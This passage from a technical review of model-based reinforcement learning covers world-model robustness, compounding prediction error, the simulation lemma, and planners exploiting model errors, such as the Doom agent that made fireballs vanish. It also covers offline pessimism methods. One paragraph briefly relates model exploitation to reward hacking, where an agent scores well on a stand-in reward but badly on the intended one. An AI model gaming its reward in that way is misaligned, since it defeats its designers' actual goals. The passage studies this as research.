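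The table gives scores for making the cheetah-like robot run, with standard deviations over three runs. TIA and Denoised MDP are versions of Dreamer designed to separate useful information from distractions, and DrQv2 is a model-free agent.

| Agent | Plain background | Unrelated video | Predictable from action and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 ± 136 | 244 ± 81 | 158 ± 46 |
| DreamerPro | 908 ± 2 | 179 ± 24 | 40 ± 9 |
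| TIA | 774 ± 23 | 549 ± 239 | 200 ± 204 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 ± 63 | 397 ± 112 | 7 ± 4 |
| PSP | 712 ± 32 | 409 ± 125 | 383 ± 24 |
| DrQv2 | 736 ± 17 | 364 ± 61 | 565 ± 36 |

DreamerV3 reproduced the coloured grid accurately but blurred or covered the robot. PSP did best of the model-based agents on this background but was well behind the model-free agent, which has no loss that rewards predicting the grid. On a harder task, making a one-legged robot stand, one of PSP's three runs succeeded and none of the other model-based agents' 12 runs did.

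Both weighting and discarding information about the last action contributed to PSP's improvement. Discarding that information alone raised DreamerV3's score from 158 to 324, while weighting by object alone raised it to 231. The grid depended on the last action, so this test may have particularly favoured an encoder that ignores that action.

TIA uses two models, one for the task and one for distractions, which together reconstruct the image. Denoised MDP keeps only information that the agent can control and that affects the reward. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models (2024)* reports moderate and variable results for Denoised MDP under distraction. Control is an unreliable guide to relevance. The agent's actions change the coloured grid, which is irrelevant to the task, while in one of VIBES's tasks an arm has to reach a target that its actions can't move. VIBES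 scored 930 on that task, and 925 without its adversary, while no other method exceeded 600. Freed and colleagues suspect that many of the other methods represent mainly what the agent controls and so lose the target.

Newer methods still rely on separating the relevant parts of a scene from distractions. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides a latent-prediction model's state into controllable and uncontrollable parts and plans with only the controllable part, assuming that distractions fall in the other. *StarWM* (2026) uses learned attention to limit reconstruction to regions that contain controllable or predictable objects. This worked better than ordinary reconstruction under visual distractions, but no single reward-free signal worked in every setting tested. Adding reward prediction fixed the failures but again tied the representation to a known task.

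### Pretrained vision

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an encoder pretrained on millions of varied images helps DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 cope with new appearances. The researchers replaced most of each agent's image encoder with a frozen pretrained network, such as DINOv2 or CLIP, followed by one trainable layer. They used ten tasks from three simulators. In most of these tasks, the agents trained with one set of colours, sizes or objects and were tested on others they had not seen.

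Agents that learned their encoder from scratch did better in most cases than agents with pretrained encoders, on both familiar and unfamiliar appearances, and learned at least as quickly. Even an encoder pretrained on images from the same tasks did worse than one learned from scratch, so differences between the pretraining images and the task images can't fully explain the result. Among the pretrained encoders, those trained on more diverse data generalised better.

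Schneider and colleagues looked for a cause by examining the world models on a pendulum swing-up task. Across the encoders, higher errors in predicting rewards went with worse performance (a correlation of −0.66). Errors in predicting the next latent state had little relation to performance (−0.22, which could easily be chance). Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks don't organise images in a way that makes rewards easy to predict. The evidence is a correlation from a single task, and one encoder had low reward errors but still performed badly.

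This explanation would also fit the success of DINO-WM. It uses frozen DINOv2 features but plans toward a goal image, so it never has to predict a reward.

### Checking a latent model before using it

An encoder trained by latent prediction can still be sensitive to small changes in its images. In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the images LeWorldModel received, but not to the goal image. LeWorldModel's success rate fell by 26 percentage points in the two-room task, 75 in Push-T, 41 in Reacher and 22 in moving a cube.

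They propose a way to measure such fragility. The model encodes a clean history and a noisy copy of it, then predicts forward from both with the same H actions. If ẑ_k and z̃_k are the two predictions after k steps, their divergence is

√( (1/H) Σ_k ‖ẑ_k − z̃_k‖² ).

The divergence between the clean and noisy predictions limits how much the noise can increase the prediction error. If the clean prediction is 3 units from the true future and the noisy prediction is 1 unit from the clean one, the noisy prediction must be between 2 and 4 units from the true future. The divergence does not measure how accurate the clean prediction is.

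If a model's encoder collapsed, noise would not move its predictions at all, so An and colleagues use two scores. The invariance radius measures how far noise moves the predictions, relative to the distance the latent state normally moves in one step. The separation rate is the share of tested pairs of different states whose predictions stay farther apart than this radius plus a margin. When they removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel, its encodings collapsed and its success in the two-room task fell to 33 per cent. The collapsed model had the best invariance radius of the models in that test, but its separation rate was only 0.07, compared with at least 0.97 for the models with SIGReg.

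Training on noisy images restored performance, and the models that recovered had a smaller radius and a higher separation rate. In Reacher, this training also improved success on clean images, so not all of the gain there came from robustness. When thresholds for these scores were chosen on two or three tasks, they identified which models had recovered on the remaining tasks with a balanced accuracy of 90 per cent. The scores also matched the change in success in 22 of 24 comparisons involving blurred or low-resolution images. PLDM showed a similar pattern under noise. Calculating the separation rate requires labels for the true states, which are available in a simulator but not in a real environment.

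### Changed dynamics

A heavy pan can look the same as a light one, so an image encoder can't distinguish them before they move. If a robot trained with pans of 1 and 2 kilograms applies a net force of 2 newtons, the lighter pan accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the heavier one at 1. If both pans are equally common in training, a model that minimises squared error without accounting for mass predicts 1.5, which is wrong for both.

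A contextual world model adds a variable c for such hidden properties and predicts

p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t, c).

In 2020, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a model that infers the context c from the most recent actions and their results, so it can estimate a pan's mass from one push. In 2024, Sai Prasanna and colleagues gave Dreamer's recurrent state-space model the true context, such as a robot's mass or dimensions, and found that its policies generalised better to values outside the training set. An engineer can supply these numbers in a simulator, but a robot in a new kitchen usually has to infer them. Even with the right c, a model may fail with a 4-kilogram pan if it has learned what happens at 1 and 2 kilograms but not how acceleration depends on mass.

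The prediction target should affect how well a model infers the context, such as the mass of a pan being pushed. A model that predicts the pan's movement gets information about its mass from every push. A model trained only on rewards and values learns to infer the mass only if the mass affects those quantities in its training tasks.

Sometimes the dynamics change without warning after training. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) changed one rule of a small grid world and let three agents continue learning: DreamerV2, the model-free algorithm PPO, and WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules about what actions do. When an event contradicts a rule, WorldCloner revises its rules and uses them to simulate the changed world, so that it can train its policy there.

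| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted fastest, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Harmless lava becomes harmful | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, while PPO never fully recovered |
| Harmful lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, while Dreamer never found the shortcut |

An agent that walks over lava soon discovers that it has become harmful, but if the agent has already learned to avoid lava, it gets no sign when the lava becomes safe. Dreamer's model would also keep training on stored experience that reflects the old rule, as it did with outdated rewards in the LoCA tests. These are likely reasons for Dreamer's failure, though Balloch's comparison doesn't separate them. In another experiment where lava became safe, Balloch compared several exploration methods. Some found the shortcut and others never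 did, and a better prediction target would not help an agent that never steps on the lava.

### Results by kind of change

Only the MuZero and VIBES comparisons in this table change the prediction target while keeping the rest of the agent largely the same.

| Kind of change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New game levels | MuZero with and without latent prediction (Anand and colleagues) | Score of 0.64 with it, 0.50 without |
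| New robot tasks | MuZero with and without reconstruction (Anand and colleagues) | Little difference |
| New mazes | PLDM and five model-free methods (Sobal and colleagues) | Only PLDM generalised from five layouts |
| New background videos | VIBES's objective and reconstruction in the same network (Freed and colleagues) | Return of 701 for VIBES, 417 for reconstruction |
| Predictable background | PSP, DreamerV3 and model-free DrQv2 (Hutson and colleagues) | Scores of 383, 158 and 565 |
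| New colours, sizes and objects | Pretrained encoders and encoders learned from scratch (Schneider and colleagues) | Learning from scratch usually did better |
| Noisy images | LeWorldModel on clean and noisy images (An and colleagues) | Success fell by 22 to 75 points |
| Changed rules | DreamerV2, WorldCloner and PPO (Balloch) | Dreamer adapted quickly to two changes but missed a new shortcut |

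## What happens when prediction errors build up over a long rollout?

Even in a familiar environment, a world model makes small errors, which can grow into large ones over a long rollout. This is called compounding error. In training, the model usually starts each prediction from a real recorded state, but in a rollout every prediction after the first starts from the model's own output. If a robot's model predicts a cup that has sunk a few millimetres into the tabletop, its next prediction may be much worse, because no recording contains such a cup and the model was never trained on what should follow. Jiang cites a 2017 study in which Erik Talvitie found that models of raw pixels easily generate impossible scenes of this kind, and that rollouts often go badly wrong afterwards.

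If a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of an error at each step, a 50-step rollout is entirely correct with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. Halving the error rate raises this to 0.61, while doubling the length at the original error rate lowers it to 0.13. Real errors are not independent, because one error can make the next more likely. Some errors also fade or make no difference.

For quantities such as position, the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. Let ε be the largest error the model adds in one step, and let L be the most by which a step can multiply an existing error. After H steps the error is at most

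ε (L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate version of this formula. With ε = 1 millimetre and 50 steps, the limit is about 1 centimetre for L = 0.9 and 1.16 metres for L = 1.1. The first case is like a marble settling into a bowl, and the second is like a pencil balanced on its tip.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much such errors can distort a policy's value. It measures the model's error by total variation distance, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a robot reaches a doorway with probability 0.8 and the model predicts 0.9, that distance is 0.1. ε denotes the largest such distance in any state.

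Suppose the model knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max. Let V be a policy's true value function and V̂ its value function in the model, with next-state probabilities p and p̂. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ p(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [p(s′ | s) − p̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′).

Let Δ be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The first sum is an average of such gaps, so it is at most Δ. In the second, the model misplaces at most ε of the probability, and two values can differ by at most R_max/(1 − γ), the most an agent could ever collect. Therefore

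Δ ≤ γΔ + γ ε R_max / (1 − γ), and so Δ ≤ γ ε R_max / (1 − γ)².

With a discount factor γ = 0.99, a per-step model error ε = 0.01 and a maximum reward R_max = 1, the upper limit on the value error is 99. No value can exceed 100, so this limit guarantees almost nothing about the accuracy of the value estimate, even though the model is 99 per cent right at every step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this argument counts some of the misplaced probability more than once. After t steps, the true and predicted distributions must still share at least (1 − ε)^t of their probability, which for ε = 0.02 and 50 steps is again 36 per cent. Keeping track of this overlap gives a limit of

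R_max [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ],

or about 49.7 in the example. They also prove that no smaller limit holds in general. In their worst case, the real environment pays 1 at every step for ever, while the model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state that never pays again.

### Why agents often do better than the bound

A 1 per cent error halves the value, as in that worst case, only if every error pushes in the same direction, removes all future reward and is irreversible. Errors in practice are often milder. A planner can also tolerate quite large errors in value if it still ranks the actions correctly.

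Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two states are. A deterministic model that places a cup 1 millimetre from its true position has the maximum error of 1, the same as a model that places it on the floor. The lemma guarantees nothing in either case. Jiang points out that a small squared error is still useful if nearby states have similar values, because the error in value is then small too. This condition fails at the edge of a table, where a difference of 1 millimetre can determine whether the cup falls.

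Jiang uses the same point to explain why world models have a worse reputation for compounding error than theory suggests. Model-free methods that learn from single transitions should accumulate error at least as fast as world models do. But the theory assumes that training reduces total variation distance, and the squared-error losses common in practice don't necessarily reduce it.

### How fast errors grow in practice

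In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks to predict one step ahead and compared their rollouts with real trajectories under the same actions. The system's stability had the largest effect on how the error grew. In a simple linear system whose disturbances die out, the error soon levelled off. As the researchers brought the system closer to instability, the error grew quickly, and it became too large to plot once the system was unstable.

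More random noise made predictions worse but did not make the error grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 to 81 numbers did not make it grow faster either, as long as the dynamics stayed about equally stable. When the error levelled off, the predictions were usually already useless for control. On the linear system, a model that always predicted zero had about the same error as the neural network, so a flat error curve is weak evidence that a model is useful.

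Researchers can isolate compounding error by comparing a prediction made from a true state with one made from the model's own output. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that predicts in long jumps through LeWorldModel's latent space. The model's second prediction had a squared error of 0.104 when it started from the true state and 0.216 when it started from the first prediction. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar test on a language model that predicts changes described in text. The researchers planted a false fact in the model's description of the current state. A step-by-step rollout carried the false fact forward, but its effect faded in a version that reasoned its way to the final state without feeding predictions back in.

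### What the errors look like

When a model generates images, people can often see the errors build up. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, list objects that appear or vanish without cause, scenes whose geometry drifts, and collisions that look physically wrong. Predictions may also blur when a model averages over several possible futures. Other errors are harder to see. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) argues that the term "compounding error" doesn't specify which kind of error grows. It separates motion described by position, velocity and acceleration from motion that obeys constraints such as mass, friction and contact. For example, a generated box could slide smoothly across the floor but travel much too far.

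Latent states can drift without anyone seeing it until a decoder is trained to turn them into images. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100 recorded actions in several latent models of robot tasks and decoded the results. A model in the style of LeWorldModel began to deviate substantially at step 50 in several trajectories. By step 100, its images were severely corrupted in all three trajectories from LIBERO Long, a set of long manipulation tasks. Part of the corruption may come from the decoder, which has to decode latent states unlike those it was trained on.

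Errors are even harder to notice in a model that predicts only rewards and values, because a predicted value of 0.7 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. He et al. could detect MuZero's growing error over longer horizons only by comparing its predicted rewards with real ones. None of these studies changes the prediction target while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so they do not show which target's errors compound most slowly.

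### Short rollouts from real states

The most direct remedy is to stop the rollout early. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu et al., 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which trains a policy on many short rollouts instead of a few long ones. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and runs the current policy in the model for k steps. MBPO then trains the model-free algorithm SAC on the results. Because the starting states come from all parts of past episodes, the agent can train on the end of a long task without simulating the whole task.

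The choice of k involves a trade-off. An older policy chose the starting states, and a longer rollout gives the current policy more influence over the imagined data, but it also adds model error. Let ε_π measure how much the two policies differ, and let ε_m′ be the model's error per step under the current policy. Janner and colleagues prove that the real return can fall below the return in these rollouts by at most an amount that simplifies to

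[2R_max / (1 − γ)] × [ γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m′ ].

Adding a step to a rollout of length k lowers the first term in the second bracket by γ^k ε_π, where ε_π is the difference between the policies, and raises the other term by the model's error, ε_m′. The extra step helps only if the reduction is larger than the increase. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m′ = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m′ is larger than ε_π, the best length is zero.

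The first bound in "When to Trust Your Model" always gave zero as the best rollout length. It assumed that the model's error under the new policy could be as large as its error on the old data plus 2ε_π, so each model step added at least twice as much error to the bound as it removed. The paper then measured how a trained model's error changed with the policy, and found that the error depended less on the policy change when the model had more training data. It justifies using the model by this measurement rather than by the worst-case theory.

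On the simulated four-legged Ant robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On the simulated one-legged Hopper, rollouts that lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the policy to learn well. The imagined data did help, since SAC learned more slowly than MBPO even when given as many updates without the model.

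With short rollouts, the agent has to rely on its value estimates for everything that happens later. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a rollout short enough to be accurate may end before a distant hazard appears.

### Training for longer rollouts

Another approach is multi-step training, which trains the model the way the agent will use it. The model predicts several steps ahead from its own outputs, and the loss compares each prediction with the recorded data. MuZero and TD-MPC2 both use this method. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found that a loss over up to ten steps increased the reward that planners earned with groups of deterministic models. The benefit varied by task, and two tasks, spinning an object with a finger and catching a ball in a cup, needed the longer loss for a high reward. Planning still failed when the horizon was too long.

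A model can also avoid using its own predictions as inputs by directly predicting the result of a whole sequence of actions. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports better value estimates and action choices with such a model than with a one-step model, but the multi-step model has more to learn.

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compared one-step and multi-step models in linear systems. If the model receives the full state, one-step training gives the lowest error once there is plenty of data. If it receives only part of the state, direct multi-step prediction can be much more accurate.

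Repeating the best one-step prediction can give a poor long-range prediction when the model doesn't observe the full state. Suppose a pendulum takes eight steps to swing back and forth, and the model receives its position, measured from the centre, but not its velocity. The best one-step prediction is 0.71 times the present position, because the pendulum could be moving either way. Repeating that prediction four times gives 0.25 times the starting position. But four steps is half a swing, so the pendulum is actually on the opposite side, at −1 times its starting position. A model that predicts four steps ahead directly can learn this exactly.

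Measurement noise has a similar effect because it also hides the true state. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) found that training on several horizons at once helped most when observations were noisy, while one-step models still performed well when the dynamics were deterministic.

A third method adds random noise to the model's inputs during training but keeps the correct next observation as the target, so the model learns to return from slightly wrong states to realistic ones. Dani Valevski and colleagues did this in 2024 with GameNGen, a diffusion model that simulates the shooting game Doom. Without the noise, its images deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still.

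Random noise may not resemble the errors a model actually makes. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a method that uses the model's own flawed predictions as training inputs. The theory links the agent's performance more closely to the model's ability to correct itself than to its one-step error. Talvitie's guarantees cover deterministic environments. In a random environment, the model might predict that an opponent will go left when the opponent went right in the recorded data, and training would then teach it to "correct" a reasonable prediction.

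### Replanning and longer jumps

Replanning after each action keeps errors from carrying over from one search to the next, but they still build up within each search. If the agent has to predict 100 steps ahead to choose its first move, replanning later does not make that prediction any more accurate.

Hierarchical models reduce the number of predictions that build on one another. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents HWM, which uses one model for short steps and another for long jumps. On recordings of real robots, the short-step model needed up to 16 predictions to look two seconds ahead, while the long-jump model needed one. The short-step model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but the long-jump model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds onward.

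Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, present ID-WM, which leaves actions out of its upper level altogether. It plans as follows:

1. A diffusion model turns the current state and a random vector into a state that the agent could reach within 25 steps. Different vectors give different reachable states.
2. The cross-entropy method searches for a series of five vectors that ends near the goal. A penalty discourages extreme vectors, which could produce impossible jumps.
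3. An ordinary world model searches for the actions that lead to each of these intermediate states in turn.
4. The agent then makes a new plan from wherever it has ended up.

Zhou and colleagues report an average success rate of 96 per cent across six settings, compared with 41 per cent for planning with a single-level model. Nearly all of the gain came from the four versions of Push-T, where the single-level planner succeeded in 10 to 21 per cent of episodes even though it also replanned. In a maze, success rose only from 97 to 99 per cent.

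The next table shows percentage success rates on Push-T from camera images, with goals at three distances. The last row gives the best result for each distance.

| Planner | Measured by | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Zhou and colleagues | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| HWM | Zhou and colleagues | 96 | 46 | 14 |
| ID-WM | Zhou and colleagues | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| DINO-WM | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | 84 | 55 | 17 |
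| HWM | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | 89 | 78 | 61 |
| LeWorldModel | Caselli and colleagues | 94 | 53 | 18 |
| LeWorldModel with long jumps | Caselli and colleagues | 89 | 39 | 15 |
| The same, searching near recorded behaviour | Caselli and colleagues | – | 64 | 33 |

ID-WM uses DINO-WM as its lower level, so comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of the hierarchy. The size of that effect is less certain, because DINO-WM and HWM both scored much lower in Zhou and colleagues' tests than in HWM's own study. With goals 75 steps away, HWM scored 14 per cent in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 61 per cent in its own study.

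Caselli and colleagues found that adding long jumps to LeWorldModel made it worse at every distance until they kept the search close to recorded behaviour. The intermediate goals were the main problem. When given intermediate states from real recordings, the lower level reached goals 50 steps away in 73 per cent of episodes. Replanning the intermediate goals lowered success from 64 to 49 per cent at 50 steps but raised it from 22 to 33 per cent at 75.

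Hierarchy can also help when the model's predictions are already accurate. On a real robot arm, HWM picked up a cup and put it in place in 70 per cent of trials, while the single-level planner never succeeded. The arm had to move away from its final position to fetch the cup, and a planner that minimises the distance to the goal tends to avoid such detours, even with an accurate model. Setting an intermediate goal at the cup removes this problem.

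## What happens when the planner exploits the model's mistakes?

Prediction errors can do harm even when they don't compound, because they affect which plan the planner chooses. The planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted return. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its return, so the chosen plan's predicted return is usually too high. Choosing actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them is called model exploitation.

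### A thousand equally good plans

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 10. The model's score for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2. The planner therefore picks a plan that the model scores at about 13.2 but that delivers 10. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

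With ten plans, the best score would average 11.5, and with a million it would average 14.9. Searching more plans therefore makes the winning prediction less accurate, even though the model hasn't changed. The agent loses nothing in this example because every plan is equally good.

The agent loses reward when the model is least reliable about the worst plans. Suppose familiar plans are truly worth 10 and unfamiliar ones 5, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. If the planner tries ten plans of each kind, the highest predicted value averages 11.5 for familiar plans and 9.6 for unfamiliar ones, so the agent usually picks a familiar plan and gets 10. If it tries 1,000 of each, the averages are 13.2 and 14.7, so it usually picks an unfamiliar plan and gets 5.

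A neural network's errors are correlated across similar plans, which gives the search fewer separate chances to find a large error. But if the search improves its plans step by step, it can reach the edge of a region of plans that the model overestimates and then climb further in. The long gradient search in AntMaze behaved this way, with the predicted distance to the goal still falling after the real distance had stopped improving.

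### Would a more accurate model prevent it?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_env(π) > J_env(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π),

where J is the expected discounted return. The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, only two kinds of model escape. One ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, and the other gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for planning. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

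The same definition describes reward hacking when it is applied to two reward functions instead of two models. In reward hacking, an agent does well on a stand-in reward but badly on the intended one. For a finite set of policies, a safe and useful stand-in reward exists under mild conditions, but the paper shows that similar conditions do not guarantee a safe and useful imperfect model.

The theorem does not bound the agent's loss, and many reversals will be too small to matter. The paper therefore also considers reversals in which both gaps exceed some amount ε. Such a reversal requires the model's error in valuing at least one of the two policies to exceed ε, so the simulation lemma limits how large these reversals can be. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a model that misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability at each step, both gaps cannot exceed 1 if γ is at most about 0.91. With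 γ = 0.99, the limit is again about 49.7.

### The agent that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a case that helped establish the term "model exploitation". The agent played a level of Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The world model compressed each image into 64 numbers, then predicted a probability distribution over the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. A small controller then trained entirely inside the model.

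In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the model's hidden state as an input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory, so it could learn to steer that state directly.

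To counter this, they made the model more random by raising its temperature, a number that controls how widely it samples from its predicted distribution. An exploit that depends on the model responding in one particular way becomes unreliable when the responses vary. The table gives average scores with standard deviations.

| Temperature during training | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
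|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The score at a temperature of 0.10 is only partly due to exploitation, because the model's monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so even a careless policy survived. Adding randomness counters exploitation, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn from. The score inside the model also could not be used to predict the best setting, which became clear only in the real game.

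### Values of states that cannot occur

An agent can also go wrong because of the value it assigns to a predicted state. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in Dyna. If the model predicts a state that can't occur, real experience never corrects that state's value, because the agent never visits it. The value depends instead on how the network was initialised and how it generalises. An update from imagined experience can then pass this uncorrected value on to a real state.

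Their example is a grid surrounded by a border of unreachable squares, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A model that has learned that "west" usually moves the agent one square to the left may predict the same move beside the border. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the border squares start with a value of 1. Walking into the wall then appears to be worth 0.9, while a goal 20 steps away is worth only 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14. Bumping into the wall lowers its estimated value, but the next imagined update raises it again.

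The researchers' remedy is to run the model backwards. Starting from a real state, the model predicts which earlier state and action could have led there, and the agent updates that imagined earlier state toward the real state's value. A false prediction then mostly affects the values of states that don't exist. The researchers had deliberately introduced the error and the high starting values in the grid. There, this method kept learning, while three versions of Dyna that updated real states toward imagined ones stalled.

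The researchers also tested models learned from data, whose only errors arose during learning. In two of three standard problems, the same three versions did worse than Q-learning with no model, so the imagined experience did harm. In the third, pole balancing, two of the three versions beat Q-learning. The backward method did best overall.

Planners that generate their own intermediate goals face a related problem, since some of those goals may be impossible to reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* finds that most such agents pursue their goals without checking whether they are feasible. Adding a network that learns to judge feasibility, and rejecting the goals it judges infeasible, substantially improved several kinds of planning agent.

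### Planning from a fixed set of data

An agent that keeps acting in its environment has some protection against exploiting its model's errors. If the model overestimates the value of a state, the agent goes there, observes what actually happens and retrains the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so the error remains and the policy can keep moving toward the overestimated state.

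Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) show this in *MOReL*. They fitted a model to recordings of simulated robots and improved a policy inside it without any safeguard. The policy's real return rose at first, but on three of four robots it could drop quickly after a few hundred updates.

The usual safeguard is pessimism, which lowers the value the planner assigns to uncertain predictions. This requires an estimate of where the model is unreliable. Most methods get one from an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, by measuring how much their predictions differ. As in Plan2Explore, the predictions differ most where data are scarce.

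Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, suppose u equals the standard deviation of the model's error and λ is 2. The best familiar plan then scores 13.2 − 2 = 11.2, and the best unfamiliar one scores 14.7 − 6 = 8.7, so the planner makes the right choice.

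The proof starts from the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. This difference is the sum, over the imagined steps, of how much the model overestimates the value of what comes next. If the penalty at each step is at least as large as that overestimate, the policy's real return must be at least as high as its penalised return in the model.

The guarantee requires u to be a true upper limit on the model's error, and nobody can compute such a limit from the data alone. It also requires a harsh penalty. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the theory sets λ at 99, so an error of 1 per cent would cancel nearly the whole reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ and use

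u(s, a) = max_i ‖Σ_i(s, a)‖,

where Σ_i is the spread that network i predicts for the next state and reward. This also penalises outcomes that are truly random, even if the model predicts their probabilities correctly.

MOReL uses a threshold instead. It measures the largest disagreement between any two of its four networks,

disc(s, a) = max_{i,j} ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖,

where f_i is the next state that network i predicts. If the disagreement is too large, the model sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward for ever. In the experiments of Kidambi and colleagues, the real return then rose almost steadily and stayed close to what the pessimistic model predicted.

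Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is better in principle, because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. On 12 sets of recordings from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, MOPO averaged 36.7 and the same algorithm without the penalty averaged 23.5, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Kidambi and colleagues report 64.4 for MOReL, but the two systems also train their policies differently, so the gap does not show that a threshold is better.

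MOPO's penalty also helped when the reward changed. In one task, the agent learned from recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead but was rewarded for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, more than the best recorded episode, while the unpenalised version scored 14. Planning without a penalty does not always fail, though. When a two-legged robot had to learn to jump, the unpenalised version scored 2,971 and MOPO scored 4,017.

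Recent papers still use both ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train real robots from recorded data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region, which is effectively a version of HALT with a reward of zero. An ensemble can still miss errors that all its networks share, and a planner is especially likely to exploit those errors because they carry no penalty.

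### How a perfect model can make things worse

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether model errors are the only problem in offline planning by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero and the methods that rely on these penalties become the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalty method, with the researchers' own method, RAVL, on recordings from partly trained policies.

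| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, real dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, real dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Across nine sets of recordings, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80 per cent on five and hardly changed on two.

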